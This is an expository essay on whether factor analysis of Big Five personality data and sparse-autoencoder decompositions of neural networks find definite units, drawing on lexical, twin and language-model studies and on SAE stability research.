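Jack Block, a psychologist who had his own theory of personality, published a long critique of the Big Five in 1995. He objected to how researchers had selected the variables and to their reliance on laypeople's vocabulary. He also argued that once researchers had named a cluster of adjectives, they treated it as an explanation. Suppose a man's friends describe him as talkative, bold and energetic, and a psychologist gives him a high score on extraversion. If the psychologist then says that he talks a lot because he is extraverted, the explanation adds little to the friends' description, which already included the word "talkative".

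Some defenders of the Big Five accept much of this. Saucier describes the lexical approach as a "descriptive nonexplanatory framework" that identifies characteristics too important for a questionnaire to leave out. The lexical researchers' reply in *The Five-Factor Model of Personality* (1996) is mainly about the vocabulary. They concede that everyday language may be an imperfect guide to psychological subtleties, but they don't think this justifies ignoring it. Costa and McCrae (1995), in *Solid ground in the wetlands of personality*, replied that Block had failed to recognize how useful a classification of traits is and had overlooked strong evidence for the model, some of it from sources other than word studies and questionnaires.

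Defenders of the Big Five relied mainly on replication. Costa and McCrae compared their scales with many questionnaires that other psychologists had written for other purposes, including Hans Eysenck's and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and could place most of the content within the five factors. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the Big Five are only an effect of Norman's 20 scales. Results from other languages need more careful interpretation, because some studies only translated an English questionnaire. The NEO inventories exist in dozens of languages, and their items tend to group in much the same way in each. But a translated questionnaire can only test whether its own items group together in another language, so one with few items about honesty won't reveal an honesty factor in Korean.

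The Big Five did less well in a harder test, which starts afresh from the dictionary of each language. In a 2001 review of such studies, Saucier and Goldberg recommended comparing the Big Five with several alternatives, including structures with one, two, three and seven factors and a different set of five from Italian and Hungarian. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) merged eleven word studies into one table of 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms. The table had large gaps because many terms had no translation. The common core had only three components, named dynamism, affiliation and order. They look much like the three factors that Saucier found in every selection of English words.

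Researchers usually report how well two factors match as Tucker's congruence coefficient, the measure that Pettersson used for the general factor of psychiatric diagnoses. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the loadings of the same word in two studies,

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If we picture the two lists of loadings as arrows, the coefficient is the cosine of the angle between them. According to a common guideline, factors with a coefficient of 0.95 or more (an angle of up to about 18 degrees) are practically the same, and those between 0.85 and 0.94 (up to about 32 degrees) are fairly similar.

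Even when Peabody and Goldberg used the same 57 English scales throughout, the coefficients between their data sets averaged about 0.75, ranging from about 0.60 for emotional stability to almost 0.90 for conscientiousness. Comparisons of five-factor structures across languages have also averaged about 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees. This is far above what unrelated factors would give, but well below the guideline for fair similarity. The largest comparison of six-factor structures, which covered 13 studies, averaged 0.75 as well, so congruence gives no reason to prefer five factors to six. That figure may overstate the similarity across languages, because the researchers rotated the factors of one study towards those of the other before comparing them, and typically only about 30% of the words had a counterpart.

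A high coefficient would not determine a factor's name either. In the example with four questionnaire items, the general factor and trait A have a congruence of 0.87, which counts as fairly similar, but a psychologist might still call one energy and the other sociability. The coefficient also does not reflect words that neither study used, such as the words for intellect missing from Cattell's list.

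Congruence doesn't resolve Block's point about explanation, because clusters can replicate perfectly whatever produces them. Researchers still often treat a factor's name as an explanation. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, write that Social Adaptation reveals the "deeper functional unity" of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness as a system for regulating social behaviour. They found through factor analysis that scores on the items for these traits rise and fall together. Such a system could produce this pattern, but so could three separate traits that help one another develop, or a habit of rating oneself favourably on everything sociable and responsible.

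## What the Big Five factors describe

Psychologists who keep finding the same five factors may be measuring how people differ, what raters believe about people, what trait words mean, or causes inside each person. They can be measuring several of these at once. Someone who rates a friend as "generous" draws on what the friend has done, on the meaning of the word, and perhaps on a guess that friendly people are usually generous. Factor analysis uses only the ratings themselves, so researchers needed other data to separate these contributions.

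### Ratings of strangers

In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students who had never met to rate one another on Norman's 20 scales. The students had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. Their ratings gave the same five factors that Norman had found among people who knew each other well.

Nobody can learn how responsible or imaginative a stranger is in fifteen minutes of silence, so the students must have filled in many of the scales from general beliefs, such as the belief that someone who looks neat is probably also responsible. Psychologists call a person's set of such beliefs an implicit personality theory. If the five factors appear even when raters know almost nothing about each other, they may partly reflect the raters' beliefs.

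David Watson replied in 1989 by comparing strangers' ratings of people with those people's reports about themselves. The two agreed better than chance, most clearly for extraversion. So the strangers had picked up some information about the people they rated, presumably from how they sat, dressed and smiled.

This doesn't fully answer Passini and Norman, because agreement with self-reports concerns where a person stands on a factor, while the factor itself depends on which trait words correlate. Suppose a student notices only how lively a stranger looks, and uses that impression to rate the stranger as talkative, adventurous and sociable. If lively-looking people do tend to describe themselves as extraverted, all three ratings will correlate with self-reports. They will also correlate almost perfectly with one another, much more than the three traits really do. The ratings would then contain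 real information about strangers, even though the student's beliefs had produced most of the factor.

Costa and McCrae (2019), in *The Five Factor Theory of Personality*, have more confidence in lay judgment. They call ordinary people "extraordinarily sophisticated judges" of traits and cite studies in which expert observers' ratings and counts of actual behaviour supported the same dimensions. The counts are more useful here than the ratings because an observer can record how often someone speaks without deciding whether that person is "talkative". Someone still has to choose which behaviours to count, but an observer's belief that talkative people are also cheerful won't increase the number of smiles counted.

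### Judgments about words alone

In 1965, the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade asked students how similar in meaning the terms in Norman's scales were, without having them rate anyone. Their answers gave factors much like Norman's. In the 1970s, he and Richard Shweder argued that ratings of people largely reflect how the rater classifies meanings, and much less what the people rated are like.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because anyone who knows English and sorts Norman's hand-picked scales by meaning will get roughly his five groups. A better test would use words that nobody had chosen to fit five factors. Peabody and Goldberg's comparison of meanings, which found a large factor of moral values, was a step toward such a test.

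Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, took the judgments instead from DeBERTa, a language model that Microsoft had trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia, books and web pages. They used 435 adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had selected mainly for familiarity. There were already 899 sets of ratings on these adjectives, 507 of them self-ratings and 392 ratings of other people. For each adjective, Cutler and Condon gave DeBERTa a sentence in which close acquaintances describe the speaker's personality with two adjectives, a blank followed by the one from the list. They then recorded the 1,024 numbers with which the model represented the blank. If "kind" and "courteous" lead the model to predict similar words in the blank, their lists of numbers will be similar.

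This gave them a table with a column for every adjective, like the table of human ratings, but with positions in DeBERTa's list of numbers as rows instead of people. They correlated the columns and ran a PCA on both tables. Without rotation, the first three components from DeBERTa resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, and matched those from the human ratings with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Only the first match reaches the usual guideline for fair similarity, but 0.79 is about as good as the typical match between personality studies in two different languages.

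Neuroticism and openness came out weakly. The fourth component had words from both, such as "emotional", "melancholic" and "philosophical", with "boastful" at the other end, and only seven adjectives had their highest loading on the fifth. This was not just due to the particular sentence and model used. Cutler and Condon chose them after trying many combinations, so they reported how much the choice mattered. Seven of eight sentences, including one about in-laws, gave much the same first three components. The choice of model mattered more. Large general models did well, while one trained on health records did poorly and one built to detect abusive comments recovered only one component. None of the 18 models produced separate components for neuroticism and openness.

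Cutler and Condon also report that about 96% of the statistically significant correlations in the human ratings had the same direction in the language model, but their figures imply a lower share. Pairs of adjectives with a significant correlation in the ratings and the opposite direction in DeBERTa made up 4.5% of *all* pairs. Fewer than half of all pairs can have been significant, since the median correlation was 0.069 and a correlation must reach about 0.086 to be significant in a sample of 899. So at most about 91% of the significant correlations had the same direction in the model, which is still high.

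### Two explanations for the match

The lexical hypothesis predicts this agreement. If speakers use trait words to keep track of real differences between people, then words for traits that often occur together in people will appear in similar contexts, and a model trained on enough text will learn this pattern. Cutler and Condon take this view and treat the agreement as support for the older rating studies. But D'Andrade and Shweder's hypothesis also predicts it. People who fill in questionnaires learned their adjectives from the same language as the model, and they could reproduce the language's associations without having observed anyone.

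Some of the associations tell us little about people because the words are near-synonyms. DeBERTa's second component puts "sedate", "restrained" and "reserved" at one end, and a rater who called someone sedate but not at all restrained would seem to have misunderstood a word. Synonyms can't explain every association, though. "Intelligent" loads 0.77 on the first component and "kind" loads 0.78, but the two words mean quite different things. Both are compliments, so the component may partly separate good words from bad ones, like the component Edwards found in self-descriptions.

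Neuroticism and openness are clearer in human ratings than in the language model. Cutler and Condon conclude that this weakens the case for counting them among the most basic dimensions, although they still consider both traits valid and worth measuring. One could also argue nearly the opposite, that if word meanings alone produce three factors, any others in the ratings are better candidates for something raters learned from people. However, the two factors are also the weakest in the human ratings, so the language-model method may be bad at detecting them.

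Cutler and Condon also suggest that the language model gives a stronger signal, because the average size of its correlations was 0.25, compared with 0.09 in the ratings. I don't find this convincing. A correlation across people is low when people combine traits in many different ways, which is what personality psychologists want to know about. It isn't obvious how large a correlation across 1,024 positions in a network's activations should be, so a larger one isn't necessarily less noisy.

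### Respondents with no childhood

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate a whole population's answers. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026), in *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, with occupations matched to the census of England and Wales. GPT-4 then played each character and gave self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives, following the 2004 English study behind the HEXACO model. As a check, GPT-4 also completed a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as each character.

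The adjective ratings did not reproduce the six factors found in humans. With five or six factors, Mercer and colleagues found clear versions of introversion and dishonesty, but no good match for conscientiousness or emotionality. They preferred a ten-factor solution, in which emotionality split into three factors. One of these was mostly about gender, with loadings of 1.07 for "womanly" and −0.96 for "gentlemanlike". Some factors, such as an interest in scholarship, looked like parts of openness.

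They chose ten factors because that solution had the highest average Cronbach's alpha. Several factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, as low as −0.56. A negative alpha usually means that some items needed reverse-scoring, as either "messy" or "overneat" would if both belonged to one factor. Most of the factors with high alphas had main words that nearly all loaded in the same direction. So they may have settled on ten partly because this criterion favors one-sided factors.

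The characters were fairly consistent. Correlations between their scores on the adjective factors and the matching questionnaire scales ranged in absolute value from 0.45 for openness to 0.93 for conscientiousness. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the same characters, its questionnaire answers matched GPT-4's adjective ratings almost as well as GPT-4's own answers did. Answers from Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, matched those ratings poorly.

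The factors depended on the biographies. In an earlier population, GPT-4 had given the characters only mild faults, such as bad time management, and no honesty factor appeared. Those characters all gave the same answer to words like "deceitful" and "treacherous", and a word can't load on a factor if the answers to it don't vary. Once the biographies included worse faults, dishonesty became the largest factor. Mercer and colleagues had in effect put the variation into the population and then recovered it, much as Thurstone recovered the dimensions of his boxes.

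GPT-4's characters produced a strong introversion factor even though they have no genes or childhood. Finding such a factor is therefore not enough to infer a biological trait. But GPT-4 learned to play introverts from text by and about real people, so this result has the same two explanations as Cutler and Condon's.

### What twins can show

If a factor such as extraversion is a real cause, genes and experiences should affect talkativeness and sociability by making people more or less extraverted. Twin studies can test this.

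Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers compare one twin's answer to an item with the other twin's answer to a *different* item. Suppose one twin's talkativeness correlates with the other's sociability at 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.15 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.30 as the genetic part of the correlation between the two items. If talkativeness and sociability correlate at 0.65 in the same person, the other 0.35 comes from influences that the twins don't share. Researchers usually call these influences environmental, but they also include passing moods and habits of answering. The calculation assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their personality.

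In the common-pathway model, every influence goes through the factor. Let $G$ be a person's genetic influences and $V$ the environmental ones, both with a variance of 1:

$$f = hG + kV, \qquad x_i = l_if + u_i = (l_ih)G + (l_ik)V + u_i$$

Here $l_i$ is the loading of item $i$, $u_i$ is what is peculiar to the item, and $h$ and $k$ are the strengths of the two influences on the factor. Dividing an item's genetic loading $l_ih$ by its environmental loading $l_ik$ gives $h/k$, which is the same for every item. The independent-pathway model drops this requirement and lets $G$ and $V$ affect each item directly:

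$$x_i = g_iG + v_iV + u_i$$

The table shows invented loadings for three items under each model. In the common-pathway columns, the items load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the factor, with $h = 0.6$ and $k = 0.8$.

| Item | Common pathway: genetic, environmental | Ratio | Independent pathways: genetic, environmental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Sociable | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.75 |
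| Bold | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.48, 0.48 | 1.00 |

In the last two columns, genes affect boldness most and the environment affects talkativeness most, so no single trait could have passed on both kinds of influence. This reasoning resembles VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, in which an outside variable had to affect all the items in proportion to their loadings.

Franić, Borsboom and colleagues (2014) compared the two models in *The big five personality traits*, using the answers of 7,900 Dutch adult twins to the NEO-FFI, a short version of Costa and McCrae's inventory. The genetic and environmental parts of the correlations each had a five-factor structure. But the common-pathway model requires their loadings to be proportional, and they were not, so the five factors did not fully account for how genes and environment affected the items. They concluded that the Big Five are better regarded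 as statistical constructs than as causes.

Other twin studies gave more mixed results. *Exploring the Etiology and Ontology of the Big Five Personality Traits* (Ebeltoft and Heiberg, 2021) reviews them and adds an analysis of 1,272 Norwegian twins, in which the independent-pathway model again fitted better. Jang and colleagues (2002) found that the common-pathway model fitted worst for each of the five domains. Johnson and Krueger's (2004) results depended on how they scored the models. The common-pathway model is a special case of the independent-pathway model and can never fit the data more closely, so researchers have to decide how much weight to give its simplicity. A strict penalty for complexity favoured a common pathway for neuroticism and extraversion, but a milder penalty did not for any domain. In a study of the six HEXACO domains, Lewis and Bates (2014) found that a common pathway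 did better for four, though in three of those it carried only the genetic influences.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single cause behind each broad domain, but they don't exclude a trait that passes on some of the influences while others reach the items directly. Exact proportionality is also a strict requirement, and a sample as large as the Dutch one can reveal small departures from it.

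The five genetic factors are weaker evidence for inherited causes than they may seem. Suppose the twins in each pair resemble each other only in sociability, and all of them believe that sociable people are talkative. Each twin will rate their own talkativeness to match their sociability, so one twin's talkativeness will correlate with the other's sociability. This correlation will appear in the analysis as a genetic link between two traits, although the twins' beliefs about the words produced it. The resemblance in sociability would still be real, so the twin data do show that the answers contain information about people.

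### Networks, composites and basic tendencies

Angélique Cramer and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the items of a trait affect one another directly. Their title includes the example "You can't like parties if you don't like people". Someone who likes people will probably enjoy parties, meet more people there and get invited to more. In this account, extraversion is a name for a group of feelings, thoughts and habits with especially strong connections, much as van der Maas's model treats general intelligence as a name for abilities that help one another. A network is compatible with the Dutch results, because genes may affect how much someone likes people while circumstances affect how often they go out.

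The example also shows a difficulty with the account, because parties consist of people. Disliking people largely implies disliking parties, so the connection may be as much a matter of meaning as of cause. *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes* gives both direct effects and overlapping meanings as reasons to abandon the common-cause model. It proposes treating each of the Big Five as a sum of its items, without any claim about what produced them, since the real process is unclear and probably too complicated to model.

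This affects how psychologists should judge a questionnaire. Under a common-cause model, items that hardly correlate are poor measures of the same thing. A composite can have items that hardly correlate, as long as people answer each one consistently from one occasion to the next. Take the nine impulsivity items that Revelle described, which correlate with one another at 0.11 on average and with themselves several weeks later at 0.52. Cronbach's alpha for the nine is about 0.53, which most psychologists would consider too low. If correlations between different items also stay at 0.11 across the gap, the *total* correlates with itself at

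$$\frac{9 \times 0.52 + 72 \times 0.11}{9 + 72 \times 0.11} \approx 0.74$$

where 72 is the number of ordered pairs of different items. The total is then a fairly stable summary of nine rather different habits. The choice also affects other results, because researchers often correct a correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of the reliability. An observed correlation of 0.30 with some outcome becomes 0.41 with alpha and 0.35 with the retest figure.

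The composite account does not provide explanations. According to the same paper, the Big Five are "hardly useful for investigating causal effects" whichever model one uses. Mõttus, Wood and colleagues (2020) argue in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* that psychologists need to look beyond the few broad traits for all three kinds of research.

Costa and McCrae defend the opposite view. Their Five-Factor Theory treats traits as "basic tendencies", which people cannot observe directly, even in themselves, and can only infer from behaviour and experience. The theory separates these tendencies from characteristic adaptations, which are the habits, skills, attitudes and relationships that a person with certain tendencies develops in a particular environment. For example, gregariousness is a basic tendency, while social skills, club memberships and a large circle of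 friends are adaptations. *If Gordon Allport was right* summarizes the theory as the view that only biology, not life experience, shapes the traits.

Block complains that "he talks a lot because he is extraverted" explains nothing. This objection is partly answered if extraversion is a biological tendency that also affects a man's friendships and choice of career, because the explanation then covers more than his talking. But the content of the explanation then depends on what the tendency is, and Costa and McCrae say that the precise mechanisms are "not yet specified".

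They cite three findings to support the theory. The same factors appear in every culture studied, parents have little lasting effect on their children's traits, and the traits are stable through most of adulthood. They think these findings make sense only if the environment has no direct effect on traits.

Each finding is weaker support than that. Ebeltoft and Heiberg challenge the first by pointing to the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia and whose answers did not produce the Big Five. If parents do lack influence, that rules out only one part of the environment. Stability can have environmental causes too, since many adults keep the same job, home and friends for decades. Ebeltoft and Heiberg cite Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), who reviewed a large number of studies and attribute most of the *increase* in stability over the course of life to the environment.

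Heritability doesn't help choose between the theories either. Estimates for personality traits average about 40%, but a sum of heritable parts is also heritable, whether or not the parts have a common cause.

The five environmental factors in the Dutch data are a more direct problem for a theory in which only biology shapes traits. McCrae and colleagues had proposed a possible explanation for such factors in 2001. What twin researchers call the environment includes whatever is left over after genetic effects are estimated, and they suspected that raters' implicit theories of personality had given this remainder much of its structure. After they corrected for this, two environmental factors remained, which they named "love" and "work". Ebeltoft and Heiberg warn that the study had serious methodological problems. The explanation also raises a problem for the genetic factors, because if raters'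 beliefs can produce the environmental factors, they could have helped to produce the genetic ones.

Five-Factor Theory might be more accurate for narrow facets than for broad domains. Costa and McCrae's examples of basic tendencies are single facets, such as gregariousness and achievement striving. Gregariousness could be a cause even if extraversion is only a convenient total of gregariousness, assertiveness, excitement-seeking and other facets. The twin results are mainly evidence against the broad domains, and each facet would need to be tested separately.

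### Differences between people and processes within them

All these accounts rely mostly on comparisons between people. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander explain why a pattern in such comparisons may not exist in any single person. For example, people who write fast also tend to write accurately, because some people are better at both, but any one person becomes less accurate when they write faster.

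Suppose we measure many people on many days. Let $m$ be a person's own average on a measure and $d$ the difference from that average on a particular day. For two measures $x$ and $y$, the covariance in a survey taken on one day is then

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{cov}(m_x,m_y) + \mathrm{cov}(d_x,d_y)$$

If the covariance between people is 0.5 and the covariance within each person is −0.2, the survey finds a covariance of 0.3. A researcher would report that the two measures rise together, although in each person one tends to fall when the other rises. A factor analysis of the survey has the same limitation because it starts from these covariances.

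In 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf collected the data needed to separate the two parts by having 22 people fill in a Big Five questionnaire repeatedly. Molenaar and Campbell later reviewed the results person by person. One factor was enough to describe the changes in some people, while others needed three, and an item could belong to different factors in different people. A survey that measured everyone once would not show any of this. Twenty-two is a small sample, but Schmiedek and colleagues found something similar for abilities when 101 young adults did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions. How well someone did on one task on a given day was a poor guide to how well they did on the others that day.

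These results refute the idea that everyone has five internal variables whose changes produce the five factors. They don't refute Five-Factor Theory, because a tendency that stays constant in a person can't cause that person's mood or behaviour to vary from day to day. The same is true of genes, which differ between people but not between days. Daily measurements mostly reflect the effects of sleep, company and work.

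Even a stable difference between people need not have the same basis in each person. Denny Borsboom and colleagues, whom Godman and Bellander quote, compare intelligence to the racing ability of vehicles. Two cars can be equally fast, one because it is light and the other because it has a powerful engine. Likewise, one person may be extraverted because they find company exciting, and another because they find being alone unpleasant. Both would get the same score, and "extraverted" would describe equally well how each compares with other people. But a psychologist who wanted to make them less dependent on company would have to treat them differently.

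Psychologists could not have learned any of this from factor analysis alone. Passini and Norman found the five factors in ratings between near-strangers, and Watson's comparison showed that even such ratings are partly accurate. The twin studies did the most to limit what the names can mean, because they tested a prediction about causes and mostly contradicted it for the broad domains. "Extraversion" is a reasonable name for how someone compares with other people on a group of related habits and feelings. Psychologists still don't know whether those habits go together because they affect one another, because several narrower traits overlap, or partly because English speakers expect them to.

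## Whether decomposing a neural network finds definite units

A psychologist who studies extraversion has people's answers but almost no access to what produced them. Researchers who study a neural network can read every number in it, rerun it on any input and change any part of it, so they might be able to discover which axes the network computes with, while psychologists could only agree on a convention. Some axes could be better than others because the network's arithmetic processes some of its numbers one at a time, or because researchers add the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

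### Neurons are not arbitrary axes

A language model passes a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a block of neurons. If $x$ is the residual stream, the neurons' activations $h$ and the block's contribution $y$ are, in the simplest case,

$$h = \phi(Wx), \qquad y = Vh$$

where $W$ and $V$ are tables of learned weights and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

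The coordinates of the residual stream are as arbitrary as the axes in a factor analysis. For any rotation $R$, we can replace $x$ with $Rx$, $W$ with $WR^{\top}$ and $V$ with $RV$. The neurons' activations stay the same because $WR^{\top}Rx = Wx$, and the block's contribution is rotated in the same way as $x$. The network's output doesn't change if we adjust its other parts to match.

Rotating the neurons changes the output, even if we rotate back after the ReLU. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, so that ReLU gives 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1, not 1 and 0. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes to a ReLU network's neurons that preserve its output. We can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same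 number. Axes that allow so few changes are often called privileged.

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues tested whether such axes are also easier to name. Their method, Network Dissection, compared the parts of an image that activate a unit with parts that people had labelled as, for example, a dog or a wheel, and counted the units that matched a concept. They then rotated a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, towards a random set of axes. The rotated layer held the same information, but the further they rotated it, the fewer units matched a concept. This is good evidence that people can't name every axis equally well, but it doesn't show that a neuron matches only one concept.

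Many neurons seemed to match several concepts. One in the vision network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that a neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also look mixed for a simpler reason. The feature directions may all be at right angles to one another but rotated away from the neurons. Researchers would then only have to find the right rotation. Superposition requires a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

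### When sparsity fixes the axes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an SAE's equations and objective in full, with $x$ for the activations and $z$ for the latents:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(z) + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

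The function $\sigma$ removes negative values, and $\lambda S(z)$ penalizes the latents' total activity. Some versions need the last term to revive latents that have stopped activating. Each latent has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the rebuilt activations. Training keeps these columns at length 1 because it could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latent activations smaller and the columns longer. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and sets all but the $k$ largest latent activations to zero.

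The penalty can distinguish between axes that reconstruct the activations equally well. If an input needs only one latent, with a value of 1, the penalty is 1. If we rotate that latent's decoder direction and a perpendicular one by 45 degrees, the same input needs two latents with values of about 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to about 1.41.

Under certain conditions, sparsity provably makes a decomposition unique. Suppose the activations are exactly $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the true feature directions and at most $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero. If we know $D$, then $z$ is unique as long as every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two such vectors, $z$ and $z'$, both give $x$, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, it must be zero.

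SAE researchers don't know $D$ either. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that the same condition also makes $D$ unique, apart from the order and scale of its columns, given enough examples with enough different combinations of active features. $D$ is unique only among matrices that have the same number of columns and represent each example with at most $k$ of them. Unlike independent component analysis, this result doesn't require the features to be independent, and it allows more features than dimensions.

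Real activations meet these conditions only roughly, if at all. Nobody knows how many features a network has or how many are active at once, and an SAE always leaves some error. Training can also get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one. Finally, an SAE has to find $z$ in a single step, using a linear map followed by a simple cut-off, whereas the theorem puts no limit on the search. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while a proper search for a sparse solution can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

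### The same activations, different latents

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights. The seed should make no difference if SAEs found a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia 160M, a small language model. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

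A match required a cosine of only 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Personality psychologists expect at least 0.85 for factors they call fairly similar. But unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so matches at 0.7 are very unlikely to be accidents.

When nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared, about 35% of each one's latents had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear labels that predicted their activity well, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So any single SAE probably misses many features that people could interpret. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, but adding latents reduced it. If larger SAEs were approaching a complete list of features, one would expect adding latents to increase the overlap.

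In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent in one SAE reappears in others. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for every latent in one of them, counted how many of the other 95 had a matching latent, meaning one whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it and unstable if at most 5% did. The table gives their results for several kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents. "Variance explained" is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

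| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's. Half or more of the latents reappeared almost every time, and they were the more important ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents, four times as many unstable as stable because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents mostly responded to details of spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of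 their automated labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. More training doesn't remove them, since their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Stability is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The ReLU version is the most stable in the table, but it explains less variance than a TopK version with about as many active latents. A perfectly stable method can still produce arbitrary axes. PCA, for example, always gives the same components for the same table. A better reason to take the stable latents seriously is that most of them disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not just on how SAEs work.

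The rotation problem may explain some of the unstable latents. As a group, the unstable latents took up fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the group's main directions in one SAE also described the group in another SAE well. But the group's effective number of dimensions was still about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap would occur by chance. To show that rotation could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they did partly recover the plane.

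With eight features active at a time, the uniqueness theorem requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent. The 20 features don't meet this condition because any three directions in a plane are dependent. An SAE can therefore describe activity in the plane with many different sets of directions. In a real network, the equivalent might be a group of latents for closely related spellings that is reproducible only as a group, not latent by latent. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability arises this way.

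### Einstein and the blue square

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its units can't be split into smaller ones. Comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds raise doubts about uniqueness. To test the other two properties, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, mainly eight trained on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

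SAE stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error increases, the combined SAE represents the same information twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the latents by their similarity to those in the smaller SAE, again with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the others turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 in stages, and the error fell on average at each stage.

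In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something, not just describing it more coarsely. Even the largest SAEs were probably incomplete, because the error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 when the number of latents increased from 49,152 to 98,304.

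Training a very large SAE does not resolve this, because larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active at a time. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with the combined one, so it favours the combination even if colour and shape vary independently. Sparsity does break the rotational symmetry, but the axes it favours depend on the number of latents, which the researcher chooses.

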